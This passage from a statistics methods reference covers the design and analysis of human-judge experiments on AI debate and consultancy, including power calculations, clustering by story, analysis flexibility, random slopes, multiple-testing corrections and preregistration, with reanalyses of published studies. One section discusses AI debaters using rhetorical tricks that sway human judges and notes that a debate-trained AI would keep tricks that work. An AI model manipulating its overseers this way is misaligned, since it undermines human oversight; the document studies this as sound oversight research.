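| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 82% | 31% |
| 60 | 60 | 1,200 | 92% | 41% |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 96% | 47% |
| 200 | 200 | 4,000 | Over 99.9% | 89% |

The last two designs take the same amount of judges' time. With 20 questions, 4,000 judgements have less than a 50% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and even unlimited judges would raise the power only to 61%. Spreading the 4,000 judgements over 200 questions raises it to 89%. When the questions already exist, as in QuALITY, or a model can write the arguments, adding questions is usually cheaper than adding judges.

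Khan and colleagues' 47 questions look adequate by this standard. Each of their static protocols had about 238 judgements, which gives 83% power to detect a difference between 88% and 78% accuracy if the only random variation is in individual judgements. Allowing for a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across questions lowers the power to 77%, and variation between the 21 judges would lower it somewhat further.

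If each protocol has its own questions, differences in difficulty no longer cancel. Suppose difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 15 points and each protocol uses 50 questions. The average difficulty of the two sets will typically differ by about 3 points by chance. A team can avoid this without collecting more judgments by using every question under both protocols, with different judges, as Khan and colleagues did.

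Results for questions about the same story may also be correlated, because a story may be confusing throughout or contain unusually quotable evidence. Michael and colleagues spread their human debates over about 54 stories and their human consultancies over about 51. In human consultancies, outcomes varied slightly less within a story than overall (0.19 against 0.20), which suggests a ρ of roughly 0.05 for stories. With 1.9 consultancies per story, that gives a design effect of only 1.04. Although they had few judges, they used enough stories to avoid the larger design effect that comes from using only a handful.

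*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a direct replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original. A replication that reused the original questions would also reproduce whatever was peculiar about them.

### An experiment with four stories

Even with hundreds of judges, an experiment's result can depend heavily on a few stories. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. They found that rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The 95% interval was 2.9 to 14.2, which implies a standard error of about 2.9 points.

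Each person gave one judgement, so there was no clustering by judge. But the 68 debates came from only four stories, with about 92 judges per story. The researchers used a model with no term for stories and calculated the interval by resampling participants. The interval therefore reflects how much the result could vary with new participants, but not with new stories.

If the true effect of the tricks varied between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, using four stories would add a standard error of 10/√4 = 5 points. The squares of the standard errors add, so the total would be √(2.9² + 5²), or about 5.8 points. The 95% interval would then run from about −3 to 20 and include zero. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would run from about 1 to 16. The result would stop being significant if the standard deviation exceeded about 6.6 points.

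These intervals are still too narrow because they treat the variation between stories as known. With four stories, a team must estimate it from only four numbers. If that variation is the main source of error, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 3.18. Even with unlimited judges, a test that allows for this uncertainty would have only about 29% power to detect a true effect of 10 points when the standard deviation between stories is 10.

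An analyst who ignored the variation between stories would get too many false positives. If the tricks had no effect on average, but their effect varied between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test based on the 2.9-point standard error would give a significant result about a third of the time instead of 5%.

Nobody knows whether the effect varied that much. Liu and colleagues released their data, so other researchers can calculate the effect in each story, although four estimates are too few to measure the variation precisely. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends reporting the number of clusters and their intraclass correlations. When there are few clusters, Lin advises against the usual cluster-robust standard errors, which correct for related observations, and suggests bias-corrected methods or a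 sensitivity analysis. Lin writes about experiments on language models, but the statistical problem is the same with people. Recalculating the interval under several assumed standard deviations, as above, is a simple sensitivity analysis.

The published interval is fine for a claim limited to these four stories. Liu and colleagues draw a wider conclusion, that people remain sensitive to manipulative rhetoric in debates, though they note that other subjects may differ from detective stories. Forty stories with the same 369 judges would have supported that conclusion much better. With a standard deviation of 10 points between stories, the total standard error would have been about 3.3 points, so an estimate of 8.6 would have had an interval of roughly 2 to 15.

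Only four debates, one per story, had no tricks, and 70.8% of the 72 people who judged them chose the side that spoke first. That share was 66.9% when the first speaker used a trick and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The tricks therefore appear to have helped only the second speaker, although a peculiarity in one or two of the four debates without tricks could have produced this pattern. The 8.6-point estimate does not show the asymmetry because it is half the gap between 66.9% and 49.7%, and so depends little on the debates without tricks.

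### Speaking order in the same experiment

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). In debates without tricks, the gap was wider, at 75% versus 32%. They write that their balanced design lets them estimate the effect of order "without confounding".

Speaking order was balanced across stories but not within them. In each story, the same side always spoke first and accused the same suspect, who was the culprit in two stories and an innocent rival in the other two. The 63% therefore comes from one pair of stories and the 41% from the other, so if the debates in one pair were harder, that difference would look like an effect of speaking order.

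The table shows how much the stories differed. The human judges are the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The readers are visitors to the website that published the original mysteries. Their column gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast for either the culprit or the rival. The last column counts correct verdicts by six model judges on the debate without tricks.

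| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | Human judges right | Readers' votes for the culprit | Model judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |

Treating each story as one observation gives averages of 69% and 40%, and an ordinary t-test on the four percentages gives a p-value of about 0.13. There are only six ways to choose which two of the four stories have the culprit's accuser speak first, so even if the order made no difference, the two easiest debates would land in that group one time in six. Adding judges could not make this comparison convincing, because it would not change those odds.

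The readers' votes make it more plausible that speaking order had a real effect. Readers of the full mysteries found the two pairs about equally hard, averaging 68% and 72%, so the stories do not obviously explain the gap. But the judges read debates that presented only selected facts, and one debate may have left out the decisive clue or made it easy to miss. The model judges read the same debates as the human judges and leaned slightly the other way. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. Either people respond to speaking order in a way that these models do not, or people and models found different arguments convincing.

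Generating each debate in both orders would have distinguished between the two explanations. This would have required more generated text but no more judges, because half the judges of each story could have read one order and half the other.

### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas above cover simple, balanced designs. Simulation is more reliable when judges leave early, questions share stories or the analysis uses a mixed model (one that includes separate terms for judges and questions). The team chooses a true effect, simulates the planned experiment thousands of times with that effect, and counts how often the analysis detects it.

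1. **Choose the effect and the variation.** Take the smallest effect of interest and a baseline accuracy, then list plausible standard deviations for judge skill, question difficulty, and the benefit of debate across judges and across questions. A small pilot estimates these poorly, so use a range of values, informed by earlier datasets where possible.
2. **Lay out the design.** Make a table with one row for every planned judgement, giving its judge, question, story, protocol and position in the session. Delete some rows at random to represent people who drop out.
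3. **Generate the judgements.** Draw random values for each judge and question, calculate the probability of a correct judgement in each row, and let the computer decide right or wrong with that probability.
4. **Run the planned analysis.** Apply the same exclusions, model and test that the real data will get, and save the estimate and the p-value.
5. **Repeat.** The share of runs with p < 0.05 is the power. With 1,000 runs, an estimate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.
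6. **Set the average effect to zero and run it again.** About 5% of the results should be significant. If many more are, the analysis is ignoring a source of variation, such as stories.
7. **Change the design.** Try more judges, more questions or fewer judgements per person until the power is high enough across the plausible values, then compare the costs.

For the third step, a suitable model for the log-odds of a correct judgement is

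a + bD + s_j + d_q + (g_j + h_q)D,

where D is +½ for debate and −½ for consultancy. The terms s_j and d_q stand for the judge's skill and the question's ease, while g_j and h_q are the extra benefit of debate for that judge and that question. The values a = 1.35 and b = 0.61 give accuracies of 84% and 74% for an average judge on an average question. Variation between judges and questions pulls the overall averages towards 50%, so the team should adjust a and b until the simulated accuracies match the intended ones.

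A 10-point standard deviation in the benefit of debate corresponds to about 0.6 on the log-odds scale at these accuracies. Coding D as 1 and 0 instead would make s_j describe skill in consultancy alone. Judd and colleagues warn about this in their own models, because someone who copies a variance from a paper that uses the other coding will simulate the wrong amount of variation.

The saved estimates also give the exaggeration ratio, which is the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Type M and Type S errors*, a tutorial for simulation software, that researchers can set further cut-offs of their own. For example, they can calculate the share of significant estimates that are at least double the true effect. With 154 debates, 96 consultancies and a true difference of 5 points, that share would be nearly 100%, because the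 threshold for significance is 10 points.

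## Analysis choices that can produce a false positive

The 5% false-positive rate assumed in a power calculation holds only if a team settles on one analysis before seeing the data. Choosing the analysis after seeing the data raises that rate, even when each choice is defensible and the team means well.

### How ordinary choices raise the false-positive rate

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to measure how often analysis choices produce false positives. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random datasets with 20 observations per condition and no true effect. They then analysed each dataset in several ways and counted how often at least one analysis gave p < 0.05.

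| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

They also produced an absurd result with real participants. Students who heard the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than students who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). According to the full account, the researchers had tested 34 students with three songs, asked a dozen questions, checked the results after roughly every ten participants and adjusted for their fathers' ages. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

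A team can raise its risk of a false positive even if it runs only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that researchers often choose a sensible analysis after looking at the data, and would have chosen a different, equally sensible one if the data had looked different. A p-value describes what would happen if the whole procedure, including the choice of test, were repeated on new data.

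Suppose debate has no effect, and a team recruits equal numbers of judges with mainstream and sceptical views. The team notices that the two protocols differ more in one group, thinks of a good reason for this and tests only that group. Although the team runs only one test, its false-positive rate is 9.75% (calculated for this reference), because it would have tested the other group if that group had shown the larger difference.

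Gelman and Loken concede that criticising researchers for analyses they never ran may seem unfair. Their argument also rests on a guess about what a team would have done with other data. But they observe that researchers accused of fishing for significance usually reply that they ran only one analysis, rather than claiming that they fixed its details in advance.

Reasonable analysis choices can lead to different results from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly fewer red cards for players with darker skin) to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables,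 and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their results.

The same people appeared in these data many times, as they do in a judge experiment, so the teams had to decide how to handle clustering. But these data were observational, and a randomised comparison needs fewer control variables. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies. The reanalysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no clear effect 24% of the time and found the opposite effect 2% of the time. Every reanalyst supported the original claim in 34% of the studies overall, and in nearly half of the experiments. Randomisation seems to reduce disagreement between analysts, but a lot remains.

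### Choices before the main experiment

Readers usually have to look for these choices in the paper itself. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) writes that, by his informal count, fewer than 10% of the hundreds of papers he had read on people working with AI had openly available data.

The first choice is which questions to use. Teams discard questions that are too easy, ambiguous or wrongly marked, and doing so after the judging can create a false difference between protocols. Suppose 40 questions each get five judgements under debate and five under consultancy, accuracy is 75% under both, and the team removes as "ambiguous" the four questions on which debate did worst. Debate will then appear about 4 points better on average (calculated for this reference, assuming equally hard questions). If both protocols share the same questions and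 the team filters them before any judge sees them, the filter can limit where the result applies but cannot create a difference between the protocols. Readers can compare the number of questions collected with the number analysed, and check whether the people who removed questions had seen the verdicts.

Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, warn that researchers who keep changing materials and instructions in response to pilots may drift towards a design that exaggerates the effect, which they call a form of procedural overfitting. The effect may be real for that exact design and disappear under a slightly different one. The comparison also becomes unfair if the team spends weeks improving its debate prompts and leaves the consultancy prompts alone. A good paper lists its pilots with dates, as Khan and colleagues did, and keeps pilot judgements out of the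 main result. Without such a list, readers cannot tell whether a successful pilot became the main experiment.

How a team selects and trains its judges can also affect the result. Dropping weak judges before random assignment does not by itself bias the comparison, but a team that tries judges out only on debates will keep those who are good at judging debates. Arnesen and colleagues retrained their model judge to remove a bias that would have favoured debate, but another team could keep retraining until debate came out ahead. A paper should state how many judges the team hired and kept, which protocols they practised on, and whether the team trained any judges after the main results began to arrive.

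### Choices during and after data collection

Some judges click through without reading, and experimenters can identify them in many reasonable ways. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 psychology articles and found that some excluded responses faster than a cut-off, which ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, while others excluded the fastest 2.5%. A judge experiment can use reading times, attention checks or the quality of written explanations. Exclusions can also affect the two protocols differently. For example, a two-minute minimum reading time will remove more judges who did read from the protocol with shorter transcripts. Readers of a study should look for the number of exclusions under each protocol and the result with everyone included.

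Stopping data collection when the result becomes significant substantially raises the false-positive rate. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who started with 10 observations per condition and tested again after each new one, up to 50, got a false positive 22% of the time. In a survey they cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at the results before deciding when to stop. Large samples do not solve this, since testing at five evenly spaced points gives a false-positive rate of about 14% whatever the final sample size (calculated for this reference).

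A paper that gives no reason for its sample size leaves this possibility open. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) point out that a series of small experiments that all produce significant results is another warning sign, because weak studies cannot keep doing so without flexible analysis or implausible luck. Three experiments with 46% power, the level estimated earlier for the human debates of 2023, would all produce significant results only about 10% of the time (calculated for this reference).

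The choice of baseline can be as flexible as the choice of statistical test. A team that has data on unaided judges, consultancy, open consultancy and the model alone can report whichever comparison favours its protocol. Readers can easily spot this if the methods section describes a condition that is missing from the results, but it is almost impossible to spot if the paper never mentions the condition.

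When judges state probabilities, researchers can measure several outcomes, including accuracy, the Brier score, the log score and the change from the judge's opening probability. The outcome a team used to plan its sample size is normally the one it cared about most. If the abstract features a different outcome, readers have reason to ask why.

Oversight matters most when the adviser is wrong, so it makes sense to analyse those cases separately from the ones where it was right. But the split turns one test into three, and if the adviser is usually right, there are few judgements from cases where it was wrong. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, judges who saw arguments for both answers had roughly the same overall accuracy as other judges, worse Brier scores (p = 0.006) and better accuracy when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers reported all three results and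 labelled the last as exploratory, but a less careful team could have presented any one of them as the main finding. A trustworthy paper reports results for both groups and tests the difference between them.

The last choice is the statistical model, where teams decide which background variables to adjust for and which differences between judges, questions and stories to allow for. A reader can check whether the adjustments are the same in every analysis and whether the result holds without them. The choice of terms for judges and questions is harder to check, and it can turn an unclear result into a significant one.

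### One comparison with two p-values

In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question they gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research.

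One outcome was the gain in the log-odds of the correct answer from the first probability to the last. The average gain was 1.00 with the suggestions and 1.17 without them. With these gains, someone who started at 50% would end at about 73% with the suggestions and 76% without them (calculated for this reference).

The researchers' primary analysis of this difference, a t-test on each participant's average gain, gave p = 0.09. Their secondary analysis, a mixed model of the individual probabilities, gave p = 0.010. The estimated differences were almost identical, at −0.17 and −0.16, so the p-values must differ because of the standard errors.

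Leaving out the background variables, the published model for the log-odds of the correct answer is

β₀ + β₁(group) + β₂(time) + β₃(group × time) + u_participant + w_topic + v_item + ε.

β₃ is the difference between the groups' gains. The term u_participant lets some people do better than others overall, but it adds the same amount before and after the research, so it cancels out of the gain. No term lets one person gain more than another in the same group, so if some people are better at online research or more easily swayed by GPT-4, the model treats those differences as unrelated chance errors on 48 separate questions. It therefore overstates how much independent information each participant provides about the gain.

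The published figures support this explanation. The following calculation was made for this reference and assumes 53 participants per group:

1. The standard deviation of participants' average gains was 0.46 with the suggestions and 0.51 without. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(0.46²/53 + 0.51²/53), or 0.094.
2. The mixed model's standard error was only 0.060. That would be correct if participants' average gains had a standard deviation of about 0.3, well below the observed values.
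3. Dividing the model's estimate of −0.16 by 0.094 gives −1.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, the same as in the primary analysis.

If 0.094 is the right standard error, a test that uses 0.060 will produce a false positive about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

The mixed model also left out nine people who hadn't answered the background questions. Their exclusion is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers found the same pattern when they dropped the background variables and included all 106 participants. Refitting the model with a term for differences in participants' gains would settle what explains the gap.

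Statisticians call the missing term a random slope. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, used simulations to show that it is needed when two groups of people are each measured repeatedly under two conditions. Without the slope, collecting more judgements from each person makes false positives more common. In simulations with 24 participants, the false positive rate was 17% when each person had four observations per condition, 27% with eight and 40% with sixteen. Models with the slope stayed at about 6%.

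Researchers sometimes leave out random slopes because including them can reduce power. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a 2025 study of how people understand accented speech, describes a split between researchers who add as many slopes as possible and those who add only slopes that significantly improve the model. Barr's results favour including the slope that matches the main comparison. After he adjusted for the difference in false positives, his models with that slope had only slightly less power than those without it.

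Recchia and colleagues named the t-test as their primary analysis before collecting the data, and they reported no significant difference. Without that commitment, a team could have published p = 0.010 as evidence that AI-written research suggestions make judges worse. Readers can often check for this problem without refitting the model. If a paper gives the mean and standard deviation of the judges' average scores, a t-test on those figures should roughly agree with the mixed model.

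### Correcting for several tests

If a team runs k independent tests at the 0.05 significance level on a protocol that has no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 18 | 60% |

A judge experiment can easily involve 18 tests, for instance with three baselines, two outcomes and three sets of questions (all questions, those where the adviser was right and those where it was wrong). Tests on the same judgements overlap, so the real chance of at least one false positive is lower than the figure in the table. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, testing two related outcomes and their average produced at least one false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests.

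The simplest remedy is to name one primary outcome in advance and define it fully. For example, a team could commit to comparing judge accuracy in debate with judge accuracy in consultancy, on all questions, including every judge who met a stated attention rule. The team can still report other outcomes, but it labels them as secondary and does not claim success based on one of them alone.

If several comparisons matter equally, the team can use the Holm correction, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% even when the tests overlap. The team sorts its k p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. That result and all later ones count as not significant.

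Khan and colleagues reported p = 0.001 for static debate and p = 0.048 for interactive debate, each compared with the matching form of consultancy. With two tests, the smaller p-value is compared with 0.025 and the larger with 0.05, so both results remain significant. The older Bonferroni correction compares both p-values with 0.025, so the interactive result would not be significant.

If a team has three equally important comparisons, correcting for multiple comparisons means it needs about a third more judgements to have 80% power at the strictest Holm threshold (calculated for this reference), which is a good reason to settle on one comparison. Correction also works only if the team knows how many tests to count. Simmons and colleagues rejected it as a general cure for flexible analysis because nobody can say how many exclusion rules or stopping points contributed to a result, and an unclear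 rule for counting them gives researchers another choice.

Researchers can report every reasonable analysis instead of choosing one. Two exclusion rules, two outcomes, two sets of questions and three statistical models make 24 combinations, which a computer can run in minutes. Simmons and colleagues recommend this approach for existing data, when it is too late to choose the analysis in advance, and have developed a version called the specification curve. If debate has an advantage of 8 to 11 points in all 24 analyses, the result depends little on those choices. Readers can also see if the advantage is statistically significant in only three of them.

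The 24 results all come from the same judgements, so their agreement does not show whether the finding would hold with new judges or questions. The team also has to leave out analyses it knows are wrong. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the p-values of 0.09 and 0.010 should not get equal weight, because the smaller one appears to come from a model that does not account for real differences between participants.

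## Preregistering a judge experiment

A team can settle most of these choices by writing them down before the first judge starts. To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, design and analysis before they collect data, usually on a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF). Readers can then check the paper against the plan. Medicine adopted the practice before psychology did. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now lists over half a million studies. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before the results exist.

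### What to write down

An entry is specific enough if two analysts working independently would do the same thing with the same data. The table gives an invented plan for comparing debate with consultancy. It uses the largest design from the earlier power calculations, which has 89% power to detect a rise in accuracy from 79% to 84%.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Judges are right more often after a debate than after a consultancy. |
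| Primary outcome | A judgement is right if the judge gives the correct answer a probability above 50%, and half right at exactly 50%. |
| Questions and transcripts | 200 questions, each about a different story, listed in an attached file. The team deposits all 400 transcripts before it recruits any judges. In a random half of the consultancies, the consultant defends the wrong answer. |
| Models and prompts | The exact version of the adviser model, its settings, every prompt in full, and the rule for choosing one speech from several drafts. |
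| Judges | 200 adults from Prolific who are fluent in English. Each judges 20 questions, ten under each protocol, in random order. |
| Exclusions | See the worked entry below. |
| Stopping rule | Recruitment ends when 200 judges have finished. Nobody compares the protocols before then. |
| Analysis | A mixed model of correct judgements, with terms for judges, for questions, and for differences between judges and between questions in how much debate helps. |
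| Fallback | Two t-tests, described below. |
| Meaning of the results | The smallest effect of interest is 5 points. The four possible readings are below. |

The fallback is easy to forget, but software often fails to fit a mixed model with this many terms. The quickest fix is to delete terms until the model runs, which can bring back the false positives those terms were there to prevent. Under this plan, the team would instead subtract each judge's accuracy in consultancy from their accuracy in debate and run a t-test on the differences. It would do the same for each question, and claim an effect only if both tests were significant.

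For the last entry, the team needs to know roughly how precise its estimate will be. If the benefit of debate varies with a standard deviation of 10 points across both judges and questions, as in the earlier calculations, the 95% interval will extend about 3 points either side of the estimate (calculated for this reference). That gives four kinds of result:

- An estimate of 9 points, with an interval from 6 to 12, would mean that debate is worth its cost.
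- An estimate of 6 points, with an interval from 3 to 9, would mean that debate helps but may not repay its cost.
- An estimate of 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4, would mean that any benefit is too small to matter.
- An estimate of 3 points, with an interval from just below 0 to 6, would settle nothing.

A team that has agreed on these readings will find it harder to describe an estimate of 3 points as promising.

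A preregistration needs more detail about models than a psychologist might expect. Vaccaro recommends giving the full version name, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of GPT-4, and the date of access, because providers can change a model's behaviour without renaming it. Prompts should appear word for word, since small changes in wording can alter the output. The plan should also cover what happens if a model refuses to argue for an answer, which could well happen when the assigned answer is false. Recruitment can also bring surprises. Recchia and colleagues allowed participants in their second study to use a substitute, and at least one handed the work to somebody else.

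Exclusion rules are often the vaguest part of a plan. Liu and colleagues planned to exclude people who failed "our comprehension check or our attention check", without describing either check. The following invented entry repairs this, using the rules they eventually applied:

> Before the debate, each person has two attempts to answer one question about the task. Anyone who fails both does not take part. After data collection, the team removes anyone who failed the question about the story or read the debate at more than 400 words per minute. Reading speed is the debate's word count divided by the time between opening the first speech and marking the last one as read. The person applying these rules cannot see the verdicts. In the paper, the team reports the number removed from each condition and repeats the main test with everyone included.

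### Eight hypotheses, then three

Recchia and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments, and the second plan avoided several problems with the first. In the first study, 192 Prolific participants each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, they gave an initial probability, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. The model had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when asked directly beforehand. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

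The plan had eight hypotheses:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| People give the correct answer a higher probability after talking to the model | Supported: about 52% to 75% |
| They become more accurate | Supported: 55% to 71% |
| They become more accurate than the model alone | Not supported: 71% against the model's 75% (p = 0.007) |
| They move towards the model's answer | Supported: about 53% to 81% |
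| They move less when the model is wrong | Supported (p = 0.02) |
| Reading both arguments increases the gain in probability | Not supported (p = 0.38) |
| Reading both arguments increases the gain in accuracy | Not supported (p = 0.43) |
| Reading both arguments makes people better at following the model only when it is right | Not supported (p = 0.48) |

The third prediction mattered most. The team had chosen its sample size to give 85% power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in this comparison. That is about 4 percentage points (calculated for this reference from the published test result), so the team found a difference of the size it had planned for, but in the opposite direction from its prediction.

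The fifth prediction is less secure because the researchers did not correct for testing eight hypotheses. Its p-value of 0.02 would not be significant under a Holm correction across all eight, where the threshold would be 0.0125 (calculated for this reference).

The planned mixed models included background variables, such as numeracy, and terms for participants and questions. Some failed to converge, meaning that the software could not find stable estimates. The plan also contained a logical error in how it grouped participants. The team corrected the error and reported simpler models alongside the planned ones. The simpler models dropped the background variables and the terms for participants and questions, so they treated several answers from one person as independent. Where both versions ran successfully, they led to the same conclusions, but a fallback that kept the term for participants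 would have been better.

Live conversation also made successful oversight harder to identify. In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer although the model's recorded answer was wrong. When the researchers read these conversations, they found that in 20 of them the participant had not caught a mistake, because the model had supported the correct answer this time and never clearly contradicted itself.

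For the second study, the team generated GPT-4's answers in advance and cut the hypotheses to three. The primary analysis for each hypothesis was a t-test on one number per participant, a test that cannot fail to converge. The plan also set conditions for moving to simpler models in the secondary analysis. A simulation had suggested that 106 participants would give 90% power to detect four extra correct answers out of 48.

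Accuracy was 73% for people who received GPT-4's research suggestions and 74% for those who did not (p = 0.19). The suggestions made no significant difference to the final log-odds of the correct answer (p = 0.13) or to the gain in log-odds, although the secondary model gave a much smaller p-value for the gain. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In both groups, people who researched a wrong answer from GPT-4 ended up more confident in it.

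The team had planned to recruit in two waves. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with suggestions did significantly worse on all three outcomes, with accuracy of 72% against 74% for those without (p = 0.027). The second wave of 39 people showed no sign of harm from suggestions, with accuracy of 75% against 74%. Between the waves, the researchers had changed the instructions, added a $15 bonus for a correct answer, and stopped requiring people who finished early to spend their remaining time checking GPT-4's claims.

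The difference between the two waves could easily be chance, so it does not show that the bonus removed the harm. Comparing the waves directly on the gain in log-odds gives a p-value of about 0.15 (calculated for this reference from the published means and standard deviations, assuming equal groups). If the team had been free to stop after the first wave, it could have published three significant results showing that AI-written suggestions harm judges. But its plan committed it to the full sample, and the team labelled the separate analysis of each wave as exploratory.

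They also recruited ten people to work without any AI, a group that was not in the plan. These ten averaged 73% accuracy, and the best two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. This suggests that judges differ a lot, but ten people are too few to show whether GPT-4's answers helped.

In the conference version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues call the first study a preliminary experiment and give it a few paragraphs. They report that the model beat participants who had not read both arguments (69%, p = 0.003) but not those who had (73%, p = 0.37). The preregistered test of whether the arguments helped (p = 0.43) appears only in the longer version, so a reader of the conference version might infer that they did.

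### The reanalysis of the sandwiching experiment

The conference version gives more prominence to the reanalysis of the conversations collected by Bowman and colleagues. The link between short conversations and correct answers to general-knowledge questions also appeared in a second set of conversations, which Bowman's team had collected with a stronger model. Conversations in that set averaged 3.6 messages when the answer was correct and 5.8 when it was wrong. In both sets, people who restarted the conversation at least once were less accurate.

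These results are consistent with participants deferring to the model only when they did not know the answer, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the tests treat about 400 conversations in each set as independent, when only a handful of people took part in the original experiment. If one of them knew more and typed less than the others, the same pattern would appear even if nobody used that strategy.

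Recchia and colleagues sensibly used this exploratory finding to design their first experiment, choosing questions that participants were unlikely to answer correctly unaided. Short conversations did not predict better answers in the new data, and the participants failed to beat the model. This is what the explanation predicts when people have little knowledge to contribute, but it does not prove that Bowman's participants used the strategy.

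### Rhetorical tricks in preregistered debates

Liu and colleagues preregistered the prediction that rhetorical tricks would shift verdicts towards the side that used them. They tried four tricks: tying a case to information that had come first (anchoring), padding speeches with an extra reason, using fallacies such as the straw man, and putting arguments in technical language. Debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any.

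The overall shift of 8.6 percentage points was significant (p = 0.002) in an analysis that ignored variation between the four stories. No single trick had a significant effect:

| Trick | Shift in points | 95% interval | p-value | After Holm correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer speeches | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 | 0.209 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| Technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
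| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 | 0.401 |

Only about 75 people judged each kind of trick. If every trick truly shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, the test of each one would have had roughly 30% power, even before the correction (calculated for this reference from the published intervals). The team could have foreseen this low power when it wrote the plan. The results provide almost no evidence about which trick is most dangerous, and a test for differences between the four found no significant difference (p = 0.956).

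An appendix lists the changes from the plan:

- **Exclusions.** The comprehension check became an entry requirement. Exclusions after the experiment depended on a question about the story and a limit on reading speed, which was not in the plan.
- **Bonus.** Judges earned $0.50 for a correct verdict instead of $1, because of the budget.
- **Recruitment.** The team paused to check data quality after 20, 80 and 160 people, instead of only after the first 20.
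- **Hypotheses.** The second hypothesis became two, one about whether each trick works and one about whether some work better than others. The team dropped a third, that people and language models would judge differently.
- **Reporting.** The paper gives shifts in percentage points, with intervals from resampling, in place of odds ratios.

Most of these are harmless. The extra pauses would have mattered if the researchers had tested the result at each one and stopped when it became significant, but they continued to the planned 400 people.

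The late exclusion rule, a reading limit, accounts for 29 of the 31 people removed. The software let people move through the debate at up to 600 words per minute, so some may have been removed for reading at a speed the experiment permitted. Still, the rule probably did not create the main result. For the shift to lose statistical significance with everyone included, the 31 excluded people would have had to move about 30 points against the side using the trick (calculated for this reference, assuming that they were otherwise as variable as the rest).

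The researchers said they dropped the comparison between people and models because it was less central to the paper. It would have been hard to interpret anyway, since models had helped choose the debates. The team showed each manipulated debate to six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away. Otherwise, the team generated a new version. It kept some debates after only one of the six judges changed its verdict.

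Because of this screening, the 8.6 points measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on at least one model. A random sample of tricks would probably have a smaller effect. The screened figure may be more relevant to oversight, because an AI system trained to win debates would also keep whatever tricks worked. But it is not an estimate of the effect of verbosity or jargon in ordinary AI writing.

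Liu and colleagues also found that the 88 people who correctly identified the side using the trick were less likely to have voted for that side (48% against 63%, p = 0.014). They suggest that noticing a trick may lead people to discount the argument. But the judges answered the questions about bias after giving their verdicts, so it is equally possible that they were more inclined to see bias in the side they had just rejected.

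### Whether preregistration changes results

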